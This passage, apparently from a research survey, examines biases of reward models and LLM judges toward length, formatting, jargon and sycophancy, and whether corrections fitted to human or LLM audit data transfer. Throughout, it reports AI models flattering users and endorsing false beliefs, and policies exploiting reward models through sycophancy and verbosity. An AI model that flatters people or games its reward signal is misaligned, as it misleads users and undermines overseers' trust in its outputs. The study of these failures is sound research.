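The researchers corrected the reward models by retraining them on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the model to prefer the chosen response to the altered one. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, sometimes with additional pairs from Chatbot Arena.

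Retraining lowered the average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average gap between how often models and humans chose the version with the stronger feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The results for individual features were less even:

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with humans (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
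|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The correction closed more than half of the gap between reward models and humans in average preference for length, but barely improved their agreement on individual pairs. The reward models already matched the human rate for structure before retraining, so the correction pushed them below it. This happened because the new examples always penalise the feature, whether or not the model favours it more than humans do. A developer therefore has to measure the gap first to know whether a correction should raise or lower the reward for a feature.

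### Formatting

To test for formatting bias, Soumik showed LLM judges two answers to each of 50 questions, one in markdown and one in plain prose with the same content. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 10 for GPT-4o.

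Two people then judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On those pairs, four of the LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Their 60 verdicts also leave a margin of error of about 13 points either way, though the highest LLM rates are well outside that range.

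People reacted to formatting differently in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the majority almost always preferred the more structured version. The instruction to make an answer "more structured" may have improved its organisation as well as its appearance. Depending on which study a developer took as the human standard, they would either correct heavily for formatting or leave it alone.

A judge's preference for markdown can also depend on the type of question. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and had no overall preference for creative writing. GPT-4o favoured markdown by 35 points for mathematics and prose by 45 points for creative writing. A single formatting coefficient for either judge would therefore depend on the mix of questions in the audit set. Models from the same company can also differ. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the markdown version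 in every pair of a similar test, although their prompt differed from Soumik's.

### Which extra words LLM judges reward

Xu and colleagues compared fifteen LLM judges on short overviews of the Moon. Each overview contained six statements from a stock of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half of the overviews also had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement. Xu and colleagues assigned these clauses so that their presence was almost unrelated to quality.

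For each set of 30 overviews, they collected a judge's verdicts on all the pairs in both orders and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a term for elaboration. They then checked how many of the five best overviews appeared in the judge's top five, with and without the correction. These are eight of the judges:

| Judge | Elaboration coefficient | Share of the best five found, uncorrected | Share found, corrected |
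|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

At face value, a coefficient of +1.78 means that Llama-3.1-8B would choose the elaborated one of two equally good overviews 86% of the time. The coefficients depend on an assumption about quality that the comparisons can't test, so they can be compared with each other in this table but not with coefficients from other studies.

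Correction helped the cheaper judges a good deal and did little or nothing for the stronger ones. The stronger judges may still be biased, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a coefficient of +0.46, but correction couldn't improve its result because it had already found all five of the best overviews. A reward model trained on Sonnet's choices between closely matched responses could still learn a slight preference for elaboration. Most of the results for the strongest judges also rest on only one to three sets of overviews.

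These judges reward the appearance of substance. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version of two responses with equal content every time, but it penalised obvious filler. A correction that penalises every token would reduce the reward for empty elaboration, but it would also add to the judge's existing penalty for filler.

Soumik's length test also used elaboration without new facts, with a language model expanding 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer version by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −4, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12 points. When the shorter response was instead a truncated copy of a complete answer, all five nearly always chose the complete one, so the judges that favoured the unexpanded answers were not simply favouring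 shorter ones.

The judges' length bias depended on the prompt as well as the model. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's margin for the longer version went from −4 to +26 points, and Claude Sonnet 4's from −12 to +6. With only 50 pairs, these shifts are imprecise. But if changing the prompt can make a neutral judge favour length, a correction fitted under one prompt may not work for the same model under another.

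The gap between an LLM judge's preference for length and that of humans can also depend on which responses are compared. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels. On the benchmark's natural pairs, the judge chose the longer response 55% of the time, compared with 56% for the human labels, so an audit of these pairs alone would have found no excess preference for length. In one subset, the worse response was designed to be superficially attractive. On those pairs, the judge chose the longer response 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for the human labels.

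In Tiwari's study, humans favoured longer responses more than the LLM judges did. Nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 responses from GPT-2, an early and very weak model. The correlations between score and length were all weak, at 0.16 for the humans, 0.09 for LLaMA-3-8B and −0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of the responses had no more than 77 characters, so the longer ones may often have been the only ones that answered the question. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used responses written under an instruction to add only length, and people mostly rejected them. Whether humans appear more or less biased towards length than an LLM judge may therefore depend on what the extra words contain.

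### Human judgments vary as well

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses two sets of human labels, which differ on jargon. In the Skywork training pairs where only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the new raters preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. A correction fitted to the Skywork labels would slightly reward jargon, while one fitted to the new raters' labels would penalize it heavily.

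The two groups judged different responses, which may explain the gap. In ordinary responses, jargon can come with expertise that readers value. The counterfactual pairs isolate the jargon, which the researchers suggest makes it more noticeable. Either set of labels could be right for the responses it covers.

Raters of the same pair often disagree too. The researchers' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and leaves out pairs without a clear majority. For length the score was 71.9%, which implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three raters choosing at random between two options would be unanimous on one pair in four, although the raters here could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity less likely. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and highest for vagueness (85.7%), where the researchers themselves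 were the raters.

A majority vote can make such a divided group appear to agree more than it does. If each rater independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it 34% of the time. A length coefficient fitted to majority votes can therefore differ from one fitted to the same people's individual votes.

Some groups of human raters agree far more than others. The scores from Tiwari's nine raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. They scored a weak model's responses from 0 to 100, and many differences in quality may have been obvious. Soumik's two raters, who had to choose between two presentations of the same content, agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

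Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well model judges agree with human ratings. They tested three recent LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On six datasets with several human ratings per item, they also measured how well each human rater agreed with the others, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. For essays by language learners, the human raters scored 0.50 and the models 0.18. For long answers to general questions, the human raters scored 0.39 and the models 0.46. The models scored higher on four of the six datasets, so a single human rater can be further from the human consensus than an LLM judge is.

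### Does the kind of judge determine the correction?

LLM judges make similar mistakes, which is the best argument for treating them as one group. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the four models agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 among the models and 0.31 with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second LLM judge is therefore a poor substitute for a human when checking the first.

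Shared mistakes don't imply a shared length bias, however. Tiwari's two LLM judges also agreed with each other more than with humans, but one scored longer responses slightly higher and the other scored them slightly lower. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed scoring conventions that were missing from the models' instructions. That would lead the models to make similar errors even if none of them favoured length or formatting. Many of Jev's confident errors were also on items where the human raters disagreed.

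LLM judges differ too much in their length bias for one correction to fit them all. Suppose a developer uses the coefficient of +1.78 from Llama-3.1-8B to correct Claude Haiku 4.5, whose coefficient is −0.50. The correction would make Claude Haiku 4.5's bias much worse, reducing how often it chooses the elaborated one of two equally good overviews from about 38% to about 9%.

Combining several LLM judges doesn't remove the need to measure each one. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling judges as if they were equally reliable can bias a ranking of chatbots. Collecting more comparisons then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Its method gives each judge a number for how strongly it responds to differences in quality. The method has no term for length, so if most of the judges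 preferred long responses, that preference would still affect the ranking.

The distinction Lamparth and colleagues draw between human and LLM audit data is therefore too coarse for choosing a correction. Knowing that a judge is an LLM gives developers good reason to check for a preference for markdown, vague answers and empty elaboration, but they can't infer the size of the bias or, for length, even its direction. "Human" is no more precise unless they also know who the raters were, what they read and how their votes were combined. Developers should measure each judge's biases separately, on responses like those it will judge, and measure again whenever they change the judge's prompt, model version or raters.

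## Is length tied to sycophancy differently for human and LLM judges?

How a length correction affects a reward model's preference for sycophancy depends partly on whether sycophantic responses are longer or shorter than the rest, and partly on how much the judge rewards length and sycophancy. Human and LLM judges may reward these traits differently even when they read the same responses. Researchers have measured how length and sycophancy go together in responses and, separately, how much people and LLM judges reward agreement. None of these studies estimates how much human and LLM judges reward both length and sycophancy on one shared set of ordinary responses, so it is still a prediction that the link between the two traits differs between human and LLM judges.

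### What a length coefficient absorbs

Suppose a judge's score for a response depends on its length $L$ and its sycophancy $S$, each measured from its average:

$$r = aL + bS + e.$$

The direct length weight $a$ is what extra length earns when sycophancy stays the same, and $b$ is the corresponding weight for sycophancy. The remainder $e$ covers everything else. If it has no correlation with length, a developer who regresses the score on length alone gets the coefficient

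$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = \frac{a\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = a + b\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the slope of sycophancy on length, or the average increase in sycophancy with each extra unit of length. The term $b\,\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias. If longer responses are also better, quality adds another term of the same kind.

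The slope $\delta$ depends only on the responses, so two judges who label the same set share it, while $a$ and $b$ belong to the judge. The coefficients for a human judge (H) and an LLM judge (M) therefore differ by

$$c_H - c_M = (a_H - a_M) + \delta\,(b_H - b_M).$$

If the judges label different responses, $\delta$ can differ as well, and then even judges with identical weights can produce different corrections.

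In this invented example, length and sycophancy are in standard deviations and $\delta$ is −0.3, so longer responses tend to be less sycophantic. The human judge has a length weight of 0.2 and a sycophancy weight of 0.5, which gives a coefficient of 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. The LLM judge has weights of 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.4 − 0.03 = 0.37. The LLM judge appears to rely on length about seven times as much as the human, although its direct weight is only twice as large.

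If a developer applies the LLM judge's correction to scores based on the human's judgments, the slope of score on length becomes 0.05 − 0.37 = −0.32. Shorter responses then tend to score higher, and in this example they are also more sycophantic. The table shows how each correction changes both sets of scores. A positive covariance in the last column means that more sycophantic responses tend to score higher.

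| Scores based on | Length correction | Slope on length | Covariance with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 0.05 | 0.440 |
| Human | Human's own (0.05) | 0.00 | 0.455 |
| Human | LLM judge's (0.37) | −0.32 | 0.551 |
| LLM judge | None | 0.37 | −0.020 |
| LLM judge | LLM judge's own (0.37) | 0.00 | 0.091 |
| LLM judge | Human's (0.05) | 0.32 | −0.005 |

Every length penalty in the table raises the covariance between score and sycophancy, including penalties fitted to the same judge they correct. Subtracting $cL$ from the score changes that covariance by $-c\,\mathrm{Cov}(L, S)$, which is positive whenever sycophantic responses are shorter. The LLM judge's own correction changes the covariance from negative to positive. Sycophantic responses originally lost more for being short than they gained for being sycophantic, but after the correction they score higher overall.

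The direction of the link between length and sycophancy also affects how similar the two corrections look. If $\delta$ were +0.3, the same weights would give coefficients of 0.35 and 0.43, shrinking the gap between the judges from 0.32 to 0.08. A length penalty would then reduce the reward for sycophancy.

A developer can avoid the problem in the coefficient by measuring sycophancy and adding it to the regression. With accurate measurements, this recovers the direct weights of 0.2 and 0.4. But if random error makes up half the variance of the sycophancy ratings, the human length coefficient is about 0.12, roughly halfway between the uncontrolled estimate and the correct one. Even subtracting the correct direct weight of 0.2 from the human-based scores leaves a slope of −0.15 on length, because sycophancy still raises scores and sycophantic responses are short. An audit of length alone would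 therefore wrongly suggest an overcorrection.

### From the scores to the policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove how such a covariance affects a policy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the ideal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$, the change in the rate of endorsement on a prompt is

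$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. The approximation holds when optimization is weak, which means a large $\beta$. In that case, the policy becomes more sycophantic if endorsing responses score higher on average than corrective ones.

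Under stronger optimization, the highest scores matter more than the average. A few endorsing responses with very high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrective responses score better on average. The same is true of best-of-N, because a larger N makes selection depend more on the top of the distribution. Optimization has little sycophancy to amplify, though, if the starting policy almost never endorses the false belief.

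These covariances compare only responses to the same prompt, unlike a pooled regression. To predict how a length correction will affect sycophancy, a developer therefore needs to know whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter than other answers to the same prompt.

### Are sycophantic responses longer or shorter?

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this link in answers to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data came from a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues on how sycophantic AI affects its users. Lamparth and colleagues used posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so endorsing the poster's behaviour went against the community's verdict. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models, 38.7% of which an LLM judge had labelled as endorsing the poster.

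After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without the adjustment for the post, the gap was 73.3 characters. Endorsing responses were shorter on average for six of the eight models.

Another measure of sycophancy from the same data had no reliable link to length. The models had also answered a question about who was at fault, and Lamparth and colleagues counted a verdict in the poster's favour as sycophantic. The open-ended responses accompanying these verdicts were 15.0 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures agreed on only 72.1% of responses. The endorsement label is more relevant because it describes the text whose length was measured, but the result shows that the link can depend on how researchers define sycophancy.

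The 124.5-character figure is the difference in length between two groups, but the formula uses the slope of sycophancy on length. The slope has the same sign, but its size also depends on how much the lengths vary. If their standard deviation were 500 characters, the correlation would be about −0.12, much weaker than the −0.3 in the invented example.

For a rough estimate of how the gap could affect a policy, suppose endorsing and other responses earn the same scores before correction and differ only in length, by those 124.5 characters. A penalty of 0.001 points per character, Huang and colleagues' fixed baseline, would give endorsing responses an advantage of about 0.12 points. With $\beta = 1$, the share of endorsing responses would rise from 38.7% to 41.7%. By the same arithmetic, if two judges' length coefficients differed by 0.001 points per character, swapping their corrections would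 change the endorsement rate by about three percentage points.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their responses from 877 characters to 734. But they also cite Beigi and colleagues, who studied how policies exploit reward models and found that exploits based on sycophancy and on verbosity looked almost the same in a reward model's internal representation. A detector trained on one kind could also detect the other, and a policy optimized to use only one also increased the other. In that setting, more sycophancy went with longer responses, so a length penalty might reduce both.

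The results may differ because sycophancy takes different forms. A response that sides with the user can leave out the other person's case. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in exploratory analyses by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic responses mentioned the other party's point of view less often. Lavish praise, however, takes extra words. In *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of Google's Gemini models, Keough (2026) describes a user who claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow". The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

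In Keough's audit, sycophancy also varied with the type of prompt. Models without extra instructions to resist sycophancy averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5 when users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities, and 1.72 when users asked for help with something unethical. If the requests for praise also drew longer answers, sycophancy would appear to rise with length in a pooled regression, even if the more sycophantic answers to each prompt were shorter. The mix of prompts in an audit set can therefore change the sign of $\delta$.

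Only one of these experiments tested whether penalising length makes a policy more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, which reduced the average response from 204 tokens to 170. They asked the model questions, challenged its answers, and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The rates were 58%, 65% and 60% respectively, with margins of error of about 6 points, so there was no significant change. The same training raised the model's stated confidence.

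This is weak evidence against the coupling. The model already gave way 65% of the time before training, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest this left little room for an increase. The test also measured whether the model kept a correct answer under pressure, whereas the link with length in the Reddit data concerned whether a model endorsed someone's behaviour when giving advice.

### How much do people reward sycophancy?

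The standard early result is from a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference. Newer work suggests that the effect is real but often small, and varies widely between datasets.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences: Chatbot Arena votes, HH-RLHF judgments by crowdworkers, and Community Alignment comparisons by annotators from five countries. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an LLM, rated how far each response validated or challenged the user's claim. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was rated more agreeable than the alternative, minus the percentage in which it was rated less agreeable.

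| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall gap includes cases where agreement is the right response, such as valid factual claims, where the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Choosing the more agreeable response in those cases doesn't show a preference for sycophancy. The last column is a closer measure of sycophancy. On that measure, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement while Community Alignment annotators slightly avoided it, so a single "human" weight for sycophancy would fit neither group.

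The gap also varied with the stakes of the conversation. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people may judge differently depending on the task. A voter on a public website may pick a personal favourite, while an annotator in a study of diverse values may think more carefully about what a good response should do.

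These gaps can't serve directly as the weight $b$ because they don't hold length fixed. The omitted-variable problem is now reversed, so the estimated preference for agreement includes part of the preference for length. In the invented example, regressing the LLM judge's scores on sycophancy alone would give −0.02 instead of the true weight of 0.1. The judge would appear to penalize sycophancy slightly because it rewards length and sycophantic responses are shorter.

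### How much do LLM judges reward it?

How much an LLM judge rewards sycophancy depends partly on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with grading rubrics based on values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose 20 values from a list of 3,602 because these were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for supportiveness told the judge to reward responses that validate the user's views and penalise those that challenge them.

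For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge whose rubric stressed the value and another with a judge whose rubric stressed its opposite. They then measured how often each copy agreed with a claim it should have challenged. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate was 39.88% for the copies trained to follow the values and 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.89%. The gap between the values and their opposites had grown steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95. It was positive for every value and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

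With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can make an LLM judge reward sycophancy, but not how much LLM judges usually reward it. It also did not include a comparison with a model trained on human judgments.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to directly comparing human and LLM judges. Its rewritten pairs help estimate the direct weights for length and sycophancy, but they change one trait at a time, which removes the natural link between the two. To predict how a length correction would affect sycophancy, a developer would have to combine those weights with a value of $\delta$ from ordinary responses.

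### Can a developer correct sycophancy directly?

The link between sycophancy and length would matter much less if the reward model no longer favoured sycophancy. But Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy is harder to remove than length bias. They gave five reward models questions with several possible answers and kept the questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's suggested answer, either right or wrong, and checked whether the model favoured it.

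| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model that ignored the suggestion would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The three Skywork models were trained the same way, but they sided with a wrong user at rates from 23.7% to 43.1%. Developers therefore can't infer a reward model's sycophancy from its training labels alone, because the underlying language model also affects it.

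Fein and colleagues tried to correct sycophancy by removing a single direction from the model's activations, which had worked for length. This couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Agreement is useful when the user is right, so the weight $b$ should change sign depending on whether the user's claim is correct, but a correction that subtracts the same amount for all agreement can't make that distinction.

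More flexible methods may do better. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, retrain the reward model to maximise

$$I(\text{preference};\, \text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, z),$$

where $z$ is the unwanted trait, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that also captures curved relationships. Since they can't calculate these quantities exactly, they train a second network to guess $z$ from the reward model's hidden states. The reward model's own training then makes those hidden states less informative about $z$.

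Li and colleagues report that this method reduced bias toward length, sycophancy and formatting, and improved the resulting policies. Their result is compatible with that of Fein and colleagues, because retraining can alter the reward model in ways that removing one direction can't. The method still requires someone to label the trait in each pair of responses. If the labels don't distinguish agreeing with users who are right from agreeing with users who are wrong, the method will discourage both.

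Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep the policy from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training. Among policies that meet this condition, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. Their definition of sycophancy counts only agreement with false beliefs, so a developer using the penalty has to know when the user is wrong. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for the conflicts on r/AITA.

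### Who decides what counts as sycophantic?

LLM judges supplied the sycophancy labels in both the Reddit analysis and the study of human preference data, so the estimate of $\delta$ depends on how accurately they labelled. If an LLM labeller misses endorsements buried among qualifications in long responses, sycophantic responses will seem shorter on average than they are. Random labelling errors would instead make the Reddit gap of 124.5 characters an underestimate.

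LLM labels can be quite accurate on yes-or-no questions. The grader Bhattacharjee and colleagues used matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Graded scores are less reliable. In Keough's audit, an LLM judge agreed well with people on whether a response refused the user's request, but its sycophancy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with theirs and averaged 0.45 points higher. A constant difference wouldn't affect the slope on length, but the weak correlation means the judge and the people often ranked responses differently.

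That comparison used only 73 responses, which Keough chose because the judge's repeated votes on them disagreed, so the correlation may be higher for ordinary responses. The human panel was also not independent, since Keough was one of the five raters and three were family members. LLM judges also disagreed with one another. When Keough had four of them score 1,200 responses, they nearly always agreed on the clearly harmless ones, but their highest and lowest scores for moderately sycophantic responses were 1.66 points apart on average.

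The choice of LLM labeller can even determine whether people seem to find more or less sycophancy than the LLM. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) scored relationship advice from chatbots by hand and compared their scores with those of LLM judges. One trait they scored was indirectness, or giving vague suggestions when the user needs firm advice. In first replies from GPT-5 Mini, people found indirectness 20 to 56 percentage points more often than Gemini 3 Flash did and 12 to 52 points less often than Claude 3 Haiku did, depending on how the user phrased the request. All the replies were limited to 100 tokens, so the study can't show whether these errors vary with length. The differences are large enough that the errors could, and a developer who relies on a single LLM labeller would have no way to notice.

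## When should both kinds of judgment yield the same correction?

Length corrections fitted to human data and to LLM data should match in two situations. In the first, a single reward model scores both datasets, and its scores rise with length along the same straight line in each. In the second, a human and an LLM judge the same responses and trade length against quality at the same rate. A developer can check most of these conditions, but can't tell from comparisons alone how much of a preference for length is bias, so matching corrections can both be wrong.

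### One reward model, two audit sets

Suppose a developer has one trained reward model and two audit sets, one with responses from a human preference dataset and the other with responses from an LLM-labelled dataset.

Lamparth and colleagues show that the choice of audit set makes no difference if the score is an exact weighted sum of the features, $r = \Phi^\top c$. Substituting this into the regression formula for the reliance coefficients gives

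$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,c = c.$$

As before, $\Phi$ is the column of measured features and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the audit set. These averages differ between the two audit sets, but they cancel. With length as the only feature, the coefficient is the sum of length times score divided by the sum of squared lengths. If every score is 0.5 times the length, responses of length 1 and 2 give 2.5/5 = 0.5, and responses of length 3 and 4 give 12.5/25 = 0.5.

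The cancellation requires an invertible matrix, so no feature can be an exact linear combination of the others. If every response in an audit set has one heading per 100 words, the regression can't separate a reward for headings from a reward for length. Counted features come close to this problem in practice. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, very short responses have little room for exclamation marks, so the number of exclamation marks partly depends on length.

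The formula also has no intercept. If the score is 2 plus 0.5 times the length, lengths of 1 and 2 give a coefficient of 1.7, while lengths of 3 and 4 give 1.06. Adding a constant feature restores 0.5 in both cases. If the level of the scores varies between prompts, the developer needs the centred version of the coefficient instead.

No real reward model is an exact sum of a few measured features, but the result still holds with some scatter around that sum. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, treat regression weights as the best straight-line approximation to whatever relationship the data contain. If the average score for each combination of features lies on a straight line, or its equivalent in several dimensions, regression recovers that line's weights however the features are distributed. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) also states the converse,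 that the weights depend on the distribution of the features if the relationship is nonlinear.

Both results assume that only the mix of feature values changes and that the relationship between features and score stays the same. Human and LLM audit sets may break that assumption even when the reward model is linear, for instance if a regression omits sycophancy and the link between sycophancy and length differs between the sets.

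Nonlinearity also adds sampling error, which is easy to overlook because a reward model usually gives the same response the same score every time. Buja and colleagues show that when the relationship is curved, random samples from a single population produce different slopes even without noise. The textbook standard error does not account for this variation. In their example, a regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, standard errors that allow for nonlinearity and uneven noise were between 0.58 and 1.84 times the usual ones. A developer who finds a gap between two length coefficients should therefore first estimate how much each would vary by chance, for instance by repeatedly resampling the prompts with their responses and refitting.

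### A reward that curves with length

Lamparth and colleagues built a simulated example to show what happens when the score is not linear. Each response has a length $L$, a second unwanted feature $U$ and a true quality $Q$. Among the starting policy's responses, all three have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with $U$ and 0.2 with $Q$. The reward model's score is

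$$r = L + U + Q + L^2,$$

but only $Q$ counts as true reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy has strength $\beta = 4$. The responses in the audit set have the same spread and correlations, but Lamparth and colleagues vary their average length $m$.

The regression includes $L$, $U$ and $Q$ but not $L^2$, so it has to approximate a curve with a straight line. The slope of the curve is $1 + 2L$, which is 1 at average length and −2 at 1.5 standard deviations below it. The coefficient for length works out as

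$$g_L = 1 + 2m + \frac{(m - m^3)\,s}{1 + m^2 s}, \qquad s \approx 1.15.$$

The coefficient is 1.000 at $m = 0$ and −1.399 at $m = -1.5$. The last term appears because the regression has no intercept. With an intercept, the coefficient would be $1 + 2m$, which is −2 at $m = -1.5$, so the missing intercept affects the size of the reversal but doesn't cause it.

The table applies their formulas to the policy trained on each version of the reward. All values are in standard deviations from the starting policy's average.

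| Correction | Coefficient removed | Average length | Average of $U$ | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| Fitted with audit mean 0 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.275 |
| Fitted with audit mean −1.5 | −1.399 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.515 |

The first correction lowers true reward by 0.10, and the second raises it by 0.14. Lamparth and colleagues confirmed these predictions with 50 simulated runs of 100,000 preference samples each, which gave −0.0997 and +0.1401.

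The second correction subtracts a negative coefficient, which adds a reward for length, so the policy writes longer responses than it would without any correction. Quality improves only because longer responses tend to be better in this example. A developer who wanted shorter responses might not consider this a success.

Lamparth and colleagues call this phenomenon *audit-distribution sensitivity*. A method of building corrections has it if changing only the audit set can change the category of outcome while the reward model, true reward, list of unwanted features, starting policy and $\beta$ stay the same. The category depends on whether true reward rises, falls or stays level, and on whether the average of any other unwanted feature changes. Here the first correction counts as harmful bias substitution even though $U$ fell, because any change in $U$ qualifies. The second counts as a contaminated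 success because quality improved but $U$ also changed.

Under this definition, two corrections can fall into the same category even if one raises true reward by 0.01 and the other by 0.14, and a developer would hardly treat those as interchangeable.

The example also depends on unusually strong curvature. The score falls with length until half a standard deviation below the average and then rises, whereas the fitted curves described earlier mostly rise and then flatten. In other simulations, Lamparth and colleagues gave the squared term a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. With that weight, by their formula, moving the audit mean to −1.5 would reduce the length coefficient from 1.00 to 0.04 without reversing its sign. For a curve that rises and flattens, an audit set of short responses would give a larger coefficient than one of long responses. The sign would change only if many responses were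 long enough for the score to decline.

With the stronger curvature, the coefficient reaches zero when the audit responses are about 0.35 standard deviations shorter than the starting policy's. If lengths had a standard deviation of 200 tokens, that would be a difference of 70 tokens, which could easily exist between two preference datasets.

But this simulation changes only the responses and contains no human or LLM labels. It therefore shows that a correction can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to who judged the responses, but not how often human and LLM audit sets differ enough to cause this. Lamparth and colleagues compare the problem to transportability, the question in causal inference of whether a finding from one population holds in another, but they don't use that field's formal methods.

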